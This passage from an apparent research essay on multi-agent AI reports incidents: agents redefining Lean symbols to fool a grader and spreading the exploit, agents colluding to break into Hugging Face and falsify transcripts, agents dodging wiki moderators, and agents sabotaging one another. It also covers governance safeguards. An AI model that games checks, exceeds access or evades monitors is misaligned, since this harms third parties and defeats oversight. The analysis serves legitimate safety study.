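In this calculation, errors compound just as much for a single agent that does all four parts with the same reliability. But a team can also lose information whenever one agent hands work to another. If Agent C misreads a table in thousands of dollars as one in millions, Agent D might have only the wrong number, while a single agent that noticed the absurd revenue could go back to the filing. But an independent checker may notice a mistake that the agent that made it would keep overlooking.

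Some of the best evidence for the benefits of discussion comes from inside single models. Evans and colleagues report that the chains of thought of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, contained something like a debate, with questioning and checking between different points of view. By encouraging this debate, the researchers showed that it helped to explain the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. No one had trained the models to debate, but the behaviour increased when training rewarded them only for correct answers.

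Evans and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning is social. It supports the case for a single system at least as strongly, because it shows that training can give one model some of the benefits of a team.

The distinction may not always be clear, though. Ananthaswamy describes a 2025 study in which researchers in Canada and Germany showed that a swarm of simple agents following simple rules is mathematically equivalent to one larger agent interacting with many environments in parallel. AI agents are much more complicated than the bees that inspired this work. If a similar result held for AI agents, whether a swarm was one system or many would depend partly on how we described it.

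*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) makes a prediction that could settle part of the disagreement. On the safety measure of CausalT5k, a test of reasoning about cause and effect, frontier models score at least 96% on questions about what one can observe, but only 20% to 75% on questions about what would have happened if something had been different. The gap is larger for more capable models. The paper predicts that neither larger models nor more training on reasoning will narrow the gap to within 10 points unless developers add an external layer to coordinate and verify the reasoning.

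A single model that closed the gap by itself would refute this prediction. Even if the prediction is right, the conclusion would be fairly modest, because the extra layer could be ordinary software around one model.

None of these results comes from a fair comparison between a team of agents and a single model. A fair comparison would give both the same tools and computing budget. Otherwise, a team of a hundred agents might do better only because it used a hundred times as much computation.

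### Will one model absorb the roles?

A network of agents can include the best single model as a member. If the other members don't interfere with it, the network can do at least as much as that model, so it should reach AGI at the same time or earlier. A lead of three weeks would make little practical difference, but a lead of three years would mean that AGI had existed for years while every individual model still fell short of it in tests.

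There are two reasons to expect a short lead. The first is that the agents in the financial example lack tools more than intelligence. Agent C can't write the report because nobody has given it a search engine or a way to run code. One capable model with all of these tools could probably do the whole job. The second is that models are improving. Tomašev and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that most models could not manage software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. By late 2026 the strongest ones often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Each such improvement removes some of the weaknesses that a patchwork would have to cover.

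Tomašev and colleagues reply that frontier models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will prefer cheaper specialists, and progress will come largely from systems that choose among them. They are probably right about everyday use, since tasks like sorting invoices don't require the most capable model. But this doesn't show that a patchwork will reach AGI first. If one expensive model could do everything a person can, AGI would exist even if most companies kept using cheaper ones.

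Another difficulty for the hypothesis is that the orchestrator, to handle any task a person could do, has to understand the task well enough to divide it up and judge the results. An agent that could do this reliably might already be close to AGI. Tomašev and colleagues can answer that financial markets combine many people's knowledge through prices without anyone understanding the whole. However, the buyers are people, who already have general intelligence and can often tell when they have made a bad purchase.

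Societies of agents could also help produce a strong single model. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that a model trained naively on its own output tends to lose rare cases, which limits what it can learn next. The paper argues that agents could avoid this by interacting, because their interactions would keep generating new data. A developer might use that data to train a single model that works without the group.

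However, agents will not merge into a single agent just because they run on one strong model. Better training can make them equally skilled, but they will still have different owners and different access to information. A hospital's agent may be allowed to read a patient's records when an insurer's agent is not, even if both run on the same model. The most likely outcome therefore seems to be a few very capable models running as an enormous number of agents. Huang and Brockman were talking about a model when they said that AGI had arrived, while Bratton and colleagues are talking about everything built around it, so both could turn out to be largely right.

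The case for societies may be stronger after AGI than before it. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), which the institute published in November, lists better coordination among agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are larger models with more data, new technical paradigms, and AI that improves itself. Once every agent has general ability, a group no longer has to make up for missing skills, but it can still divide work too large for one agent, as companies do with people.

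### Where safety work has to look

If AGI arrives as one model, its developer can apply most of the methods in Google DeepMind's 2025 plan. The developer knows the model exists, can test it before release, and can restrict access to it. A patchwork of agents might have no single developer and no release date. New orchestration software could also give dangerous abilities to a group of agents that had all passed their individual tests.

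| | One model | A team run by one company | An open network with many owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs testing? | The model and its tools | The whole team, with new tests when its orchestration changes | Groups of agents as they form |
| Who can stop it? | Its developer, unless the weights are public | The company that runs it | Possibly nobody acting alone |
| What could testers miss? | Aims or abilities that the model hides | Abilities that appear only when the agents work together | Groups that nobody knows exist |

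Tomašev and colleagues suggest some signs to look for in an open network: the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete, how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. Tracking these signs would be difficult because each company sees only its own traffic. The operator of a marketplace might notice that two agents had begun to trade a thousand times a day, but not that both were also working with a third agent elsewhere.

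The paper also argues that groups of agents have an advantage, because overseers can regulate messages and transactions between agents more easily than the hidden workings of one mind. It proposes controlled markets with several layers of safeguards to exploit this. The advantage is real if the agents write to each other in ordinary language and someone has designed the market to keep records. But those conditions are least likely to hold in a patchwork of agents that forms without a designer, which is the paper's main concern.

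Interactions would need attention even if a single model reached AGI first. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that such a model would still deal with weaker agents, institutions and people, and that verifying each agent separately does not fully assure the whole system. Neely concludes that companies should make one named person accountable for the entire system, not just the model inside it.

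Teams run by one company are probably the best place to start, because they already exist and it is clear who is responsible for them. Google already tests each model together with its likely tools. Extending this to teams will be hard, because 20 agents can form more than a million different groups of two or more. Testers will have to concentrate on the groups that the orchestration is likely to create, and retest when it changes.

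## What goes wrong when many AI agents interact?

To test a group of agents, people need some idea of how groups fail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides the failures into three types:

- Miscoordination: agents share a goal but fail to work together towards it.
- Conflict: agents have different goals and cause harm as they compete to achieve them.
- Collusion: agents cooperate when people need them to act independently.

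Driving is one of the report's case studies. Suppose two self-driving cars meet head-on in a narrow lane. One has learned to swerve to its left and the other to its right, so they end up on the same side and crash. Both cars swerved to avoid a collision, and either would have been safe among cars that followed its rule.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a conflict that arose in an experiment where Anthropic gave several Claude agents the same code and told some to convert it to one programming language and some to another. Each instruction was an ordinary programming request, but no result could satisfy all of them. The agents tried to shut one another down, and escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

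Anderson also gives an example of collusion, in which Claude formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a test where AI agents run competing businesses. Cartels benefit all their members by raising prices at customers' expense. Anthropic traced the behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and it disappeared when the company left that training out of a later model.

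Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. Agents that readily cooperate should have fewer accidents like the one in the narrow lane, but they may be easier to recruit into a cartel. Agents that resist outside influence are harder to recruit, but they may fight over shared code.

A group of agents can also do harm when its members coordinate exactly as their user intends. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage. The hackers had one instance split the campaign into tasks that each looked harmless, so the other instances that carried them out had little reason to refuse.

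### The experiment with 100 mathematicians

Google DeepMind's best-known study of misbehavior in a group of agents began as a study of collaboration. The researchers had not set out to test whether agents would cheat, according to The Next Web's article *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues published the study in September 2026 as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. The institute's essay *Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm* is based on it.

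One hundred agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment and had a randomly chosen persona with a mathematical speciality. The instructions presented the agents as peers at a scientific conference. They had to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. The problems ranged from easy exercises to open questions, such as whether a Fermat number (17 and 257 are examples) can be divisible by the square of a prime.

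The agents could post on a public bulletin board, send one another direct messages, and read a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added the file to the library. The agents could also send complaints to what they took to be the organisers.

All the agents received the same warning that their proofs had to be genuine and that the organisers would detect any attempt to get around the checks and give it zero credit. But only the grader enforced this, and it had a serious gap. It checked the form of each file and whether the program ran, but not whether the statement the agent had proved still meant the same thing as the original conjecture.

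The run started at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had properly solved 37 problems. Then one agent, prover-theta, submitted a legitimate answer that the grader misread because of a bug. While working around the bug, it discovered a much more useful grader exploit (a way to earn a high score without doing the task). It could redefine a problem's symbols, without changing the wording, so that the conjecture became trivially true. A student could similarly "prove" that every number is even by first redefining "even" to mean "equal to itself".

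Prover-theta saved the method in its notes as a breakthrough to use in future runs. The grader accepted its false proofs, and the system automatically published them in the library. Other agents searching the library for good techniques worked out how the false proofs had succeeded and copied the method. Some later passed it on in messages. Within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. They averaged one false solution every 48 seconds, compared with one honest solution every 92 seconds before, even though the remaining problems were presumably harder.

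Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives the researchers' breakdown of the agents' behaviour:

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the instructions and used the exploit |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat, and warned others, complained, boycotted the task or proposed repairs |
| Unaware solvers | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

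The widely reported figure of 14% understates how readily these agents cheated, because most of them never noticed the opportunity. Of the 38 that did, 14 cheated, or about 37%. It is hard to know what the other 62 would have done if they had noticed it. They might have cheated at the same rate, or at a higher one after watching others cheat for longer.

### Why some honest agents changed their minds

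One of the converts' two main reasons for cheating was that they stopped believing the warning, given with the instruction not to cheat, that the organisers would catch cheats. An agent called prover-mu was at first afraid of getting zero credit, but after seeing in the library that the grader had accepted other agents' false proofs, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff."

The other reason was competition. Each problem closed permanently once an agent's proof was accepted, so cheaters took away problems that honest agents were still working on. Prover-nu tried to beat the cheaters "with math alone" and started cheating only after losing problems to them. Prover-zeta recorded an "ethical dilemma", then cheated faster as the problems ran out.

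*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026) illustrates the same pressure with a hundred fishing boats. A radio warning tells them to turn back because whales are nearby. Ninety obey and come home empty, while ten carry on and return with a catch, so fewer boats may obey the next time. Bariach concludes that a group of aligned agents isn't necessarily aligned as a group. DeepMind's experiment partly supports this, since the five converts were honest until the rules rewarded their competitors for cheating. But the exploiters didn't need that pressure to cheat, so the experiment also shows ordinary misalignment in individual agents.

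It doesn't fit neatly into the three types of failure, either. The agents that cheated shared a method, which looks like collusion, but they were also competing for the same problems. Many seem to have learned the method by reading a file in the library, without agreeing to cooperate.

### Why the protest failed

Among the whistleblowers, Prover-beta examined the library, found that the new proofs were fake, and told three other agents that they had been "swindled". It then filed complaints and wrote in its journal that it would prove nothing more until someone restored integrity. Prover-rho reproduced the exploit in its own environment to confirm that it worked, but didn't submit a false proof. It reported the flaw, posted a public warning and quit. Others asked the organisers to take away the cheats' credit and reopen the problems.

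No one read the complaints until the researchers found them after the run, and the agents had no power to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. Paglieri and his colleagues call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity." The first half of that judgement seems clearly right, because one person watching the complaints could have stopped the run within minutes.

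The agents' tactics were also poorly suited to the situation. A boycott works when someone needs the boycotters' labour, but here it only reduced competition for the remaining problems. When prover-rho warned everyone on the public board, it wrote that all the problems were already gone, so honest agents who read the warning could no longer act on it.

Preventing the agents from communicating would have slowed the spread of the exploit, but it might not have helped overall. The whistleblowers discovered the fraud by reading the same library, and would probably have missed it otherwise.

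### What repeat runs can show

The Next Web and tbreak both report that the division into cheats, converts and whistleblowers appeared again in independent runs. The first run alone could easily have been a fluke, because one agent's lucky discovery set off everything that happened in it.

Repeating an experiment under the same conditions can't show which of them caused the result, so the exact shares of agents that behaved in each way are not a good guide to what other groups will do. Researchers would have to change the conditions one at a time. Fewer honest agents might adopt the exploit if several could earn credit for the same problem. If the organisers publicly rejected the first false proof, the warning would be credible and the exploit might not spread. Running the experiment with a different model would show how much of the behaviour is specific to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

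### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents behaved much worse than the mathematicians, with far less dissent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the agents came to share an unauthorised message board and why most of the agents on it attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts.

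OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a secret string. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. One agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents could read the folders' names, so it wrote a request for help as a folder name. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in.

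The agents soon found a way to calculate the secret string for any task. Submitting it would have earned them a perfect score. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the string improperly. OpenAI used no such scorer, but the agents spent days trying to deceive one.

The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records there that would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and early the next morning it found a way to extract files from one of the company's servers. After another agent confirmed the method, participation among the agents on the board rose from about 20% to more than 90%. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer,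 while 21 mentioned helping other agents.

The message board was collusion on a large scale, but the agents also had trouble coordinating. They developed conventions for claiming a task, asking others to hold off, and vetoing a plan. These sometimes worked well. One agent announced a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Other agents overwrote shared files or accidentally impersonated one another, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

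Some agents even gave up their own chances of success to help the group. One agent, which handed out hundreds of assignments, had others recruit agents near the end of their computing budgets. The recruits ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might teach the rest something about the scorer. A few described this as altruistic, but many already thought their own score was lost, so they would have had little to lose.

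### Why almost nobody objected

Wijk and colleagues found one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. They searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none of these agents did.

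This is a striking contrast with the 24% of whistleblowers in the DeepMind experiment, and there are several possible reasons for it:

- DeepMind's agents had a place to send complaints, even if nobody read them. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they had no way to report what they saw, though they didn't look for one.
- Agents usually found the message board while they were already looking for a way to cheat. As Anderson points out, the board therefore attracted agents that were more likely to approve of it. DeepMind's whole population could see the library, including those with no interest in cheating.
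- The models were different. About 95% of the agents on the board ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release.
- OpenAI thinks that training models to work as subordinates of other agents played an important part in making them defer to the group.

The evidence doesn't show how much each of these mattered. We also can't conclude that 90% of OpenAI's agents would join a cyberattack if invited, because the test runs involved tens of thousands of agents and most never appeared on the main board.

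Another weakness of the findings is that the investigators couldn't read millions of words themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that these agents made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were studying, and could have lied. Agents had also falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The broad outline seems reliable because the messages themselves also support it, but the figures for motives are rough.

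Wijk and colleagues report that the group achieved some things its members probably couldn't have achieved separately. For example, some of their experiments required one agent to end its run while others watched what happened. In a more controlled test, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Anderson reports that, for the same amount of text processed, such teams found about as many flaws as agents working independently. The two findings are compatible because finding a flaw in one piece of code rarely requires help, whereas a long attack involves many different jobs.

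### The agents on the German wiki

A few weeks earlier, another set of OpenAI's agents had turned a public wiki into a message board for exchanging answers. The agents were doing timed research tasks on the web and were supposed to be able to read pages but not change them. They discovered that some old wiki software accepts edits through requests that normally only fetch a page, and used this to post on DSEWiki, a dormant German site for programmers.

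OpenAI agents posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over about six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents chose their own names, so the number of agents is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that they shared answers as well as tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors.

Willison (2026) sets out the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The agents began posting on DSEWiki on 24 May, and a human moderator removed their pages on 2 June. They returned in much larger numbers on 16 June and made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with titles beginning with ZZZ. Apart from a short burst in early July, activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI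 had intervened.

The backup copies show how a group can adapt to oversight without an overall plan. Only one agent had to notice the pattern, post a warning and suggest a new kind of title. The moderator was then working against every agent that read the message.

OpenAI (quoted by Reuters) and the researchers who discovered the wiki (quoted by Fortune, 2026) both consider the wiki separate from the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that, within days, volunteers had found more sites that agents had used.

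It isn't known how so many agents chose the same obscure site. Willison suggests that the model may have learned in training to use this wiki, because earlier agents had scored well by going there. The agents might instead have chosen it independently, since models with similar knowledge may pick the same meeting place without arranging one. When the researchers were looking for places where agents could have left messages, they asked a different model, Kimi K3, for examples of suitable software. The program behind DSEWiki was second on its list of wikis.

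Unplanned communication is hard to prevent by closing channels one at a time. OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it replaced its software store on 6 July, but its agents had built new ones by the evening of 8 July. The agent that started the main board didn't know that another already existed. Anderson notes a similar case at the UK AI Security Institute, where instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

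### Was it only role-play?

DeepMind's agents had personas and were supposedly at a conference, so they may have been continuing a story, which language models are good at. Prover-rho's complaint that "This conference is a sham!" suits a familiar character, the indignant mathematician who discovers fraud. Prover-phi guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems to test the agents' alignment, and it might have behaved well because it thought it was being watched.

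Role-play probably explains much of the tone. It explains the behaviour less well, since the agents examined real files, ran real tests and emptied the pool of problems. The blog Astral Codex Ten suggests judging such cases by whether the behaviour has real causes and real effects. It gives the example of a man playing a barbarian warlord at a fair who recruits a horde and robs the local bank, which loses its money even if he was acting the whole time.

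That settles whether people should care about the behaviour, but whether the agents were role-playing still matters for predicting it. If the conference story led agents to blow the whistle, a company that gave its agents no such story might see less whistleblowing. An experiment could test this quite cheaply by giving half the agents plain instructions without personas. OpenAI's hacking tasks didn't present the agents as scientists at a conference, and hardly any agents protested, but too many other conditions differed for this to be strong evidence.

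### Was it only a weak checker?

The agents could submit those 34 false proofs only because the grader had a gap. Some of the agents suggested a stricter checker that would compare each proved statement with the original conjecture. The weak checker explains why cheating was possible and so well rewarded, but not why agents with the same opportunity behaved differently. Paglieri and his colleagues also argue that repairing graders one flaw at a time is a contest that favors fast and persistent cheats.

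The Hugging Face case gives a better reason to doubt that stricter checking is enough. OpenAI's agents did more harm because they thought their scorer was much stricter than it was. If they had known it checked only the final string, they could have cheated quietly and finished. Instead they tried to falsify their transcripts and broke into another company to learn what the scorer checked.

In all three cases, the agents had a measurable target that some of them could not reach honestly. Some of DeepMind's conjectures were open problems, many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible, and the web research tasks had a time limit. A stricter checker would not remove the pressure to cheat, but also letting agents report that a task was impossible without losing credit might help a good deal.

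### Goals and motives

The cases are strong evidence that behaviour can spread through a group of agents. DeepMind's researchers traced the exploit from one agent's notes to the library and then into other agents' notes. At OpenAI, an agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its own task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

There is much less evidence that the groups had lasting goals of their own. Nearly everything OpenAI's agents did was connected to getting a better score on their tasks. The agent that coordinated much of the other work hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the programs the agents had to break into. When others found no sign of a connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. The new message boards don't show that a group survived the loss of the old board, since similar agents in similar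 circumstances could have the same idea again.

Anderson argues that such temporary goals can still be very dangerous. Copies of one model tend to react alike, so whatever triggers such a goal in one copy may trigger it in thousands at once. He also expects groups to develop more ambitious goals over time, because agents with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit others. This is plausible, but he acknowledges that the evidence from Hugging Face is mixed, because the group grew quickly without its goals becoming more ambitious.

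Moral motives are even harder to establish. DeepMind's exploiters and whistleblowers had the same weights and core instructions, so they must have differed because of their personas, chance, or what each agent happened to see first. Calling the model itself honest or dishonest on this evidence would be misleading. The whistleblowers' instructions also prohibited cheating, so an agent that reported a breach may just have been following them.

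They also had something to gain, because honest agents would have had another chance to earn credit if the organisers had cancelled the false proofs and reopened the problems. A more informative experiment would make agents lose something by reporting, for example a share of the credit for their team's false proofs. If about a quarter still reported them, that would be better evidence that something other than self-interest motivated them, although it would not rule out obedience or role-play.

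## What rules and oversight could govern communities of agents?

The whistleblowers in DeepMind's experiment uncovered the fraud but had no way to stop it. Google DeepMind researchers had already published three papers on rules that might have helped, the first a year before the institute opened. Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero co-wrote all three.

The papers treat a community of agents as a market in which agents hire one another and trade data, computing power and services. Many of the tools they propose come from financial regulation. A financial regulator can't read traders' minds, so it decides who may trade, keeps records and punishes fraud. This approach is promising for AI agents too, since their reasoning is becoming harder to read.

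### Designed and accidental economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent economies by origin and permeability. Origin is whether somebody designs the economy or it emerges without a plan as people adopt agents. Permeability is how easily events in the agent economy can affect the human economy, and vice versa. The examples in the table are illustrative.

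| | Nearly closed to the human economy | Open to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | A laboratory market where agents trade with play money | A supervised market where agents arrange real deliveries under spending limits |
| Emergent | Agents in an online game begin trading items that nobody can sell for cash | Shopping, sales and booking agents deal with one another across the internet |

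They expect an emergent and very open economy unless people intervene. Agents would take part in the human economy at speeds no person could follow. Their warning example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading sent US share prices plunging. The market largely recovered within about half an hour, as Baronchelli (2026) recounts in *Who governs the swarm?* A similar failure among agents that handle wages, rents and medical supplies could do more lasting damage.

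One way to make an economy less open is to give agents their own currency, which people can exchange for ordinary money only at supervised points. If prices in the agent economy collapse, most of the losses stay there. Complete closure would make agents much less useful, because they could never do things like book a real hotel room. A sensible compromise, which the paper also suggests, is to have agents prove themselves in a closed economy before they work in high-risk sectors.

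No single company can choose how open the economy is. If one developer restricts its agents and the others don't, the economy stays open and the cautious developer's customers get worse service.

### Four layers of defence

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues designed them for the possibility that a network of agents reaches AGI before any single model does, but most of them would be useful anyway:

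- market design, which sets the rules and incentives for everyone;
- baseline safety, which each agent must meet before it can enter;
- monitoring and oversight of the market as a whole;
- regulation from outside, including liability law and insurance.

Market design begins with insulation. Agents get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person checks important actions before they take effect. Firewalls also separate agents within the market. For example, an agent that runs code can't directly call one with access to private data and must send its request through a monitored channel instead.

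The market also charges agents for harm they cause others. If an agent fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries, searches get slower and less accurate for everybody. The operator could charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low one for something new. A tiny tax on every message would also discourage spam. At a hundredth of a cent per message, an agent that sends 200 messages pays two cents, while one that sends ten million pays $1,000.

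Circuit breakers slow or stop trading when something looks wrong, such as a sudden jump in transactions or one group of agents buying up most of the computing power. The response can range from higher fees for a few agents to a pause on all non-essential activity. A breaker might have caught the cheating mathematicians, because the grader suddenly began accepting proofs much faster.

At the baseline layer, each agent needs a certificate that it resists manipulation, its own sandbox, and a reliable off switch. The off switch is hard to build because an agent may have handed parts of its work to many others, which will carry on after it stops unless the command reaches them too. Overseers also need a safe way to restart everything after a false alarm.

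Safety checks cost money, which creates adverse selection. If checks make an agent 10% more expensive and buyers can't tell which agents have been checked, buyers will choose the cheaper agents, and careful developers will lose business or drop the checks. Visible safety certificates would let careful developers charge more, though Tomašev and colleagues concede that a complex task's risks are often hard to estimate in advance. Compulsory checks for certain tasks, such as handling money or health data, seem more dependable because no competitor can save money by skipping them.

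Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one layer to be sufficient, and they want layers that fail for different reasons. If four layers each stopped 80% of attacks independently, only 0.16% of attacks would get past all four. But if three of the layers relied on the same AI model, and any attack that got past one got past all three, they would work as a single layer and 4% of attacks would get through, 25 times as many.

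### Identity and reputation

An overseer can't punish an agent it can't identify, so the market would give each agent a permanent cryptographic identifier linked to a verified legal owner. If an agent creates another, the new one inherits the link. Agents use their identifiers to sign messages, so others can tell who sent them. Some of OpenAI's agents began doing something like this on their own after others impersonated them.

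In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues add verifiable credentials, which are signed digital certificates. For example, a marketplace might give a seller's agent a certificate for 500 completed sales. The seller's agent stores it and shows it to a buyer's agent, which checks the signature. The certificate is useful only to the extent that the buyer trusts the marketplace. An agent's reputation would then consist of many specific certificates from different issuers, which is more informative than a single score because an agent with an excellent record in translation may still be unfit to manage a pension.

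Agents could still manipulate reputations. One might accept only easy tasks, or a buyer might falsely report failures to ruin a competitor. An owner could also build up a good record with an expensive model and then quietly replace it with a cheap one. To prevent this, certificates would have to apply to a particular version of the agent, and secure hardware could confirm which version was running.

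Fake identities are a more basic threat. If anyone can create new identifiers at will, a fraudster can abandon a bad reputation and start again, or carry out a Sybil attack by creating, say, 10,000 agents that recommend one another. A partial defence is proof of personhood, which shows that each account belongs to a different person. BrightID checks people's connections to others who are already verified, while Worldcoin scans people's irises.

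Proof of personhood works well when each person should get one share of something. It is less useful in ordinary commerce, where a company may have good reasons to run thousands of agents, and it doesn't stop people from renting out their identities. A deposit for each agent would probably be a better defence in commerce, because every new identity would then cost money.

This record-keeping threatens privacy, and a negotiating agent could be at a disadvantage if others knew too much about its owner. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof would let the agent show that it can afford a purchase without revealing its whole budget.

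### Auctions with equal budgets

Agents acting for different people will often compete for the same thing. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests settling some of these conflicts with auctions in which every user starts with the same amount of agent currency. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed the "envy test" for fairness, which a division passes if nobody prefers another person's goods and leftover money to their own.

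For example, suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits and both want the last hotel room by the beach. The room is worth 60 credits to Ana and 40 to Ben. Ana's agent wins it for 50. The room and her remaining 50 credits are worth 110 to Ana, more than Ben's 100 credits. They would be worth only 90 to Ben, so he prefers his 100. Neither prefers the other's share, so the division passes the test, and Ben's agent has more credits left to spend on something he cares about.

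Agents with equal budgets can still differ in skill. In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a market in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees. According to Baronchelli, people with a stronger model sold for more and bought for less. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. People with the weaker agent didn't notice and rated their deals about as fair as the others did.

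Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the position of people who have no agent. For shared public resources, one solution would be to give everyone's agent the same bidding software. That would be much harder to impose on private trade, where a better negotiator is part of what people pay for.

### How authority and responsibility pass down a chain

An agent that receives a large task will often delegate parts of it to other agents, which may delegate further. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish delegation from dividing up work, because whoever delegates a task also hands over some authority and responsibility. Their basic rule is that an agent should pass on only the permissions the smaller task requires, and never all of its own.

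*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example of a chain's first link. Alice owns an agent and gives it a signed credential to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The credential works only for that agent and expires automatically. Suppose the agent then hires one agent to look up prices and another to make a $5,000 purchase. The first needs access to price data but no money, and the second needs permission to spend $5,000 on that purchase. If a criminal takes control of the purchasing agent, Alice can lose $5,000 instead of $50,000.

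*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes the rule formally, using a graph in which users, agents and tools are points and each act of delegation is an edge. Along every edge, the recipient's authority must stay within the delegator's. In simplified notation, if *A(x)* is the set of things that *x* may do, then *x* can delegate to *y* only when *A(y) ⊆ A(x)*.

This rule isn't quite enough for a budget, because someone also has to keep track of the total. Alice's agent could give ten others permission to spend $50,000 each. Every link would satisfy the rule, since none of the ten could spend more than Alice's agent, but together they could spend $500,000.

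*Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds other limits that an owner might set. A permission could apply only in the European Union, expire on Friday, go no further than two links down the chain, or require approval from two of three managers. The framework mostly controls access to resources, because it is much harder to list everything an agent may do. But such controls can fail if the systems that enforce them are weak, as when OpenAI's agents posted on the German wiki despite their read-only access.

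If agent A hires B and B hires C, A may have no contract with C and no way to observe it. B therefore checks C's work and sends A a signed report. A checks B's own work and whether B checked C's work properly.

Liability follows the same contracts. Suppose bad data from C costs A $10,000. A claims the money from B, which can't excuse itself by blaming C. B then tries to recover it from C. If C has disappeared and left only a $2,000 deposit, B loses $8,000. This gives B a good reason to choose C carefully, or at least to demand a larger deposit. (The money in each case belongs to the agents' owners.)

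A signature proves who sent a report, but not that the report is true. B may be tempted to approve C's poor work to meet its own deadline. The paper proposes having an outside body certify B's checking, and delegating only work that somebody can verify. If a task is too vague to check, B should divide it until the parts can be checked. This is practical for software, which B can test, but much less so for business strategy, where a plan can be bad even if every part looks fine.

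In a long chain, each agent may also carry out a request that looks harmless without considering what it is for. The hackers who used Claude for espionage exploited this by splitting their campaign into harmless-looking requests. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human owner for new authority. They make most sense before an action that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment. If agents stopped to ask about every small step, people would soon approve requests without reading them.

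### When does cheating pay?

The market's main penalty is the loss of a bond, money that an agent deposits with a neutral holder before taking on a high-stakes task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a version in which the work counts as good unless the buyer challenges it within a set period and deposits a matching bond. If an automatic check can't settle the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents decides who loses their bond.

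Whether this deters cheating depends on three numbers:

- *G* is what the agent gains by cheating if nobody catches it.
- *p* is the probability that somebody does catch it.
- *L* is what it then loses.

Suppose a cheating agent is caught with probability *p*, gains *G* if it is not caught, and keeps none of the gain and loses *L* if it is. The agent gains on average from cheating when (1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or equivalently when *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

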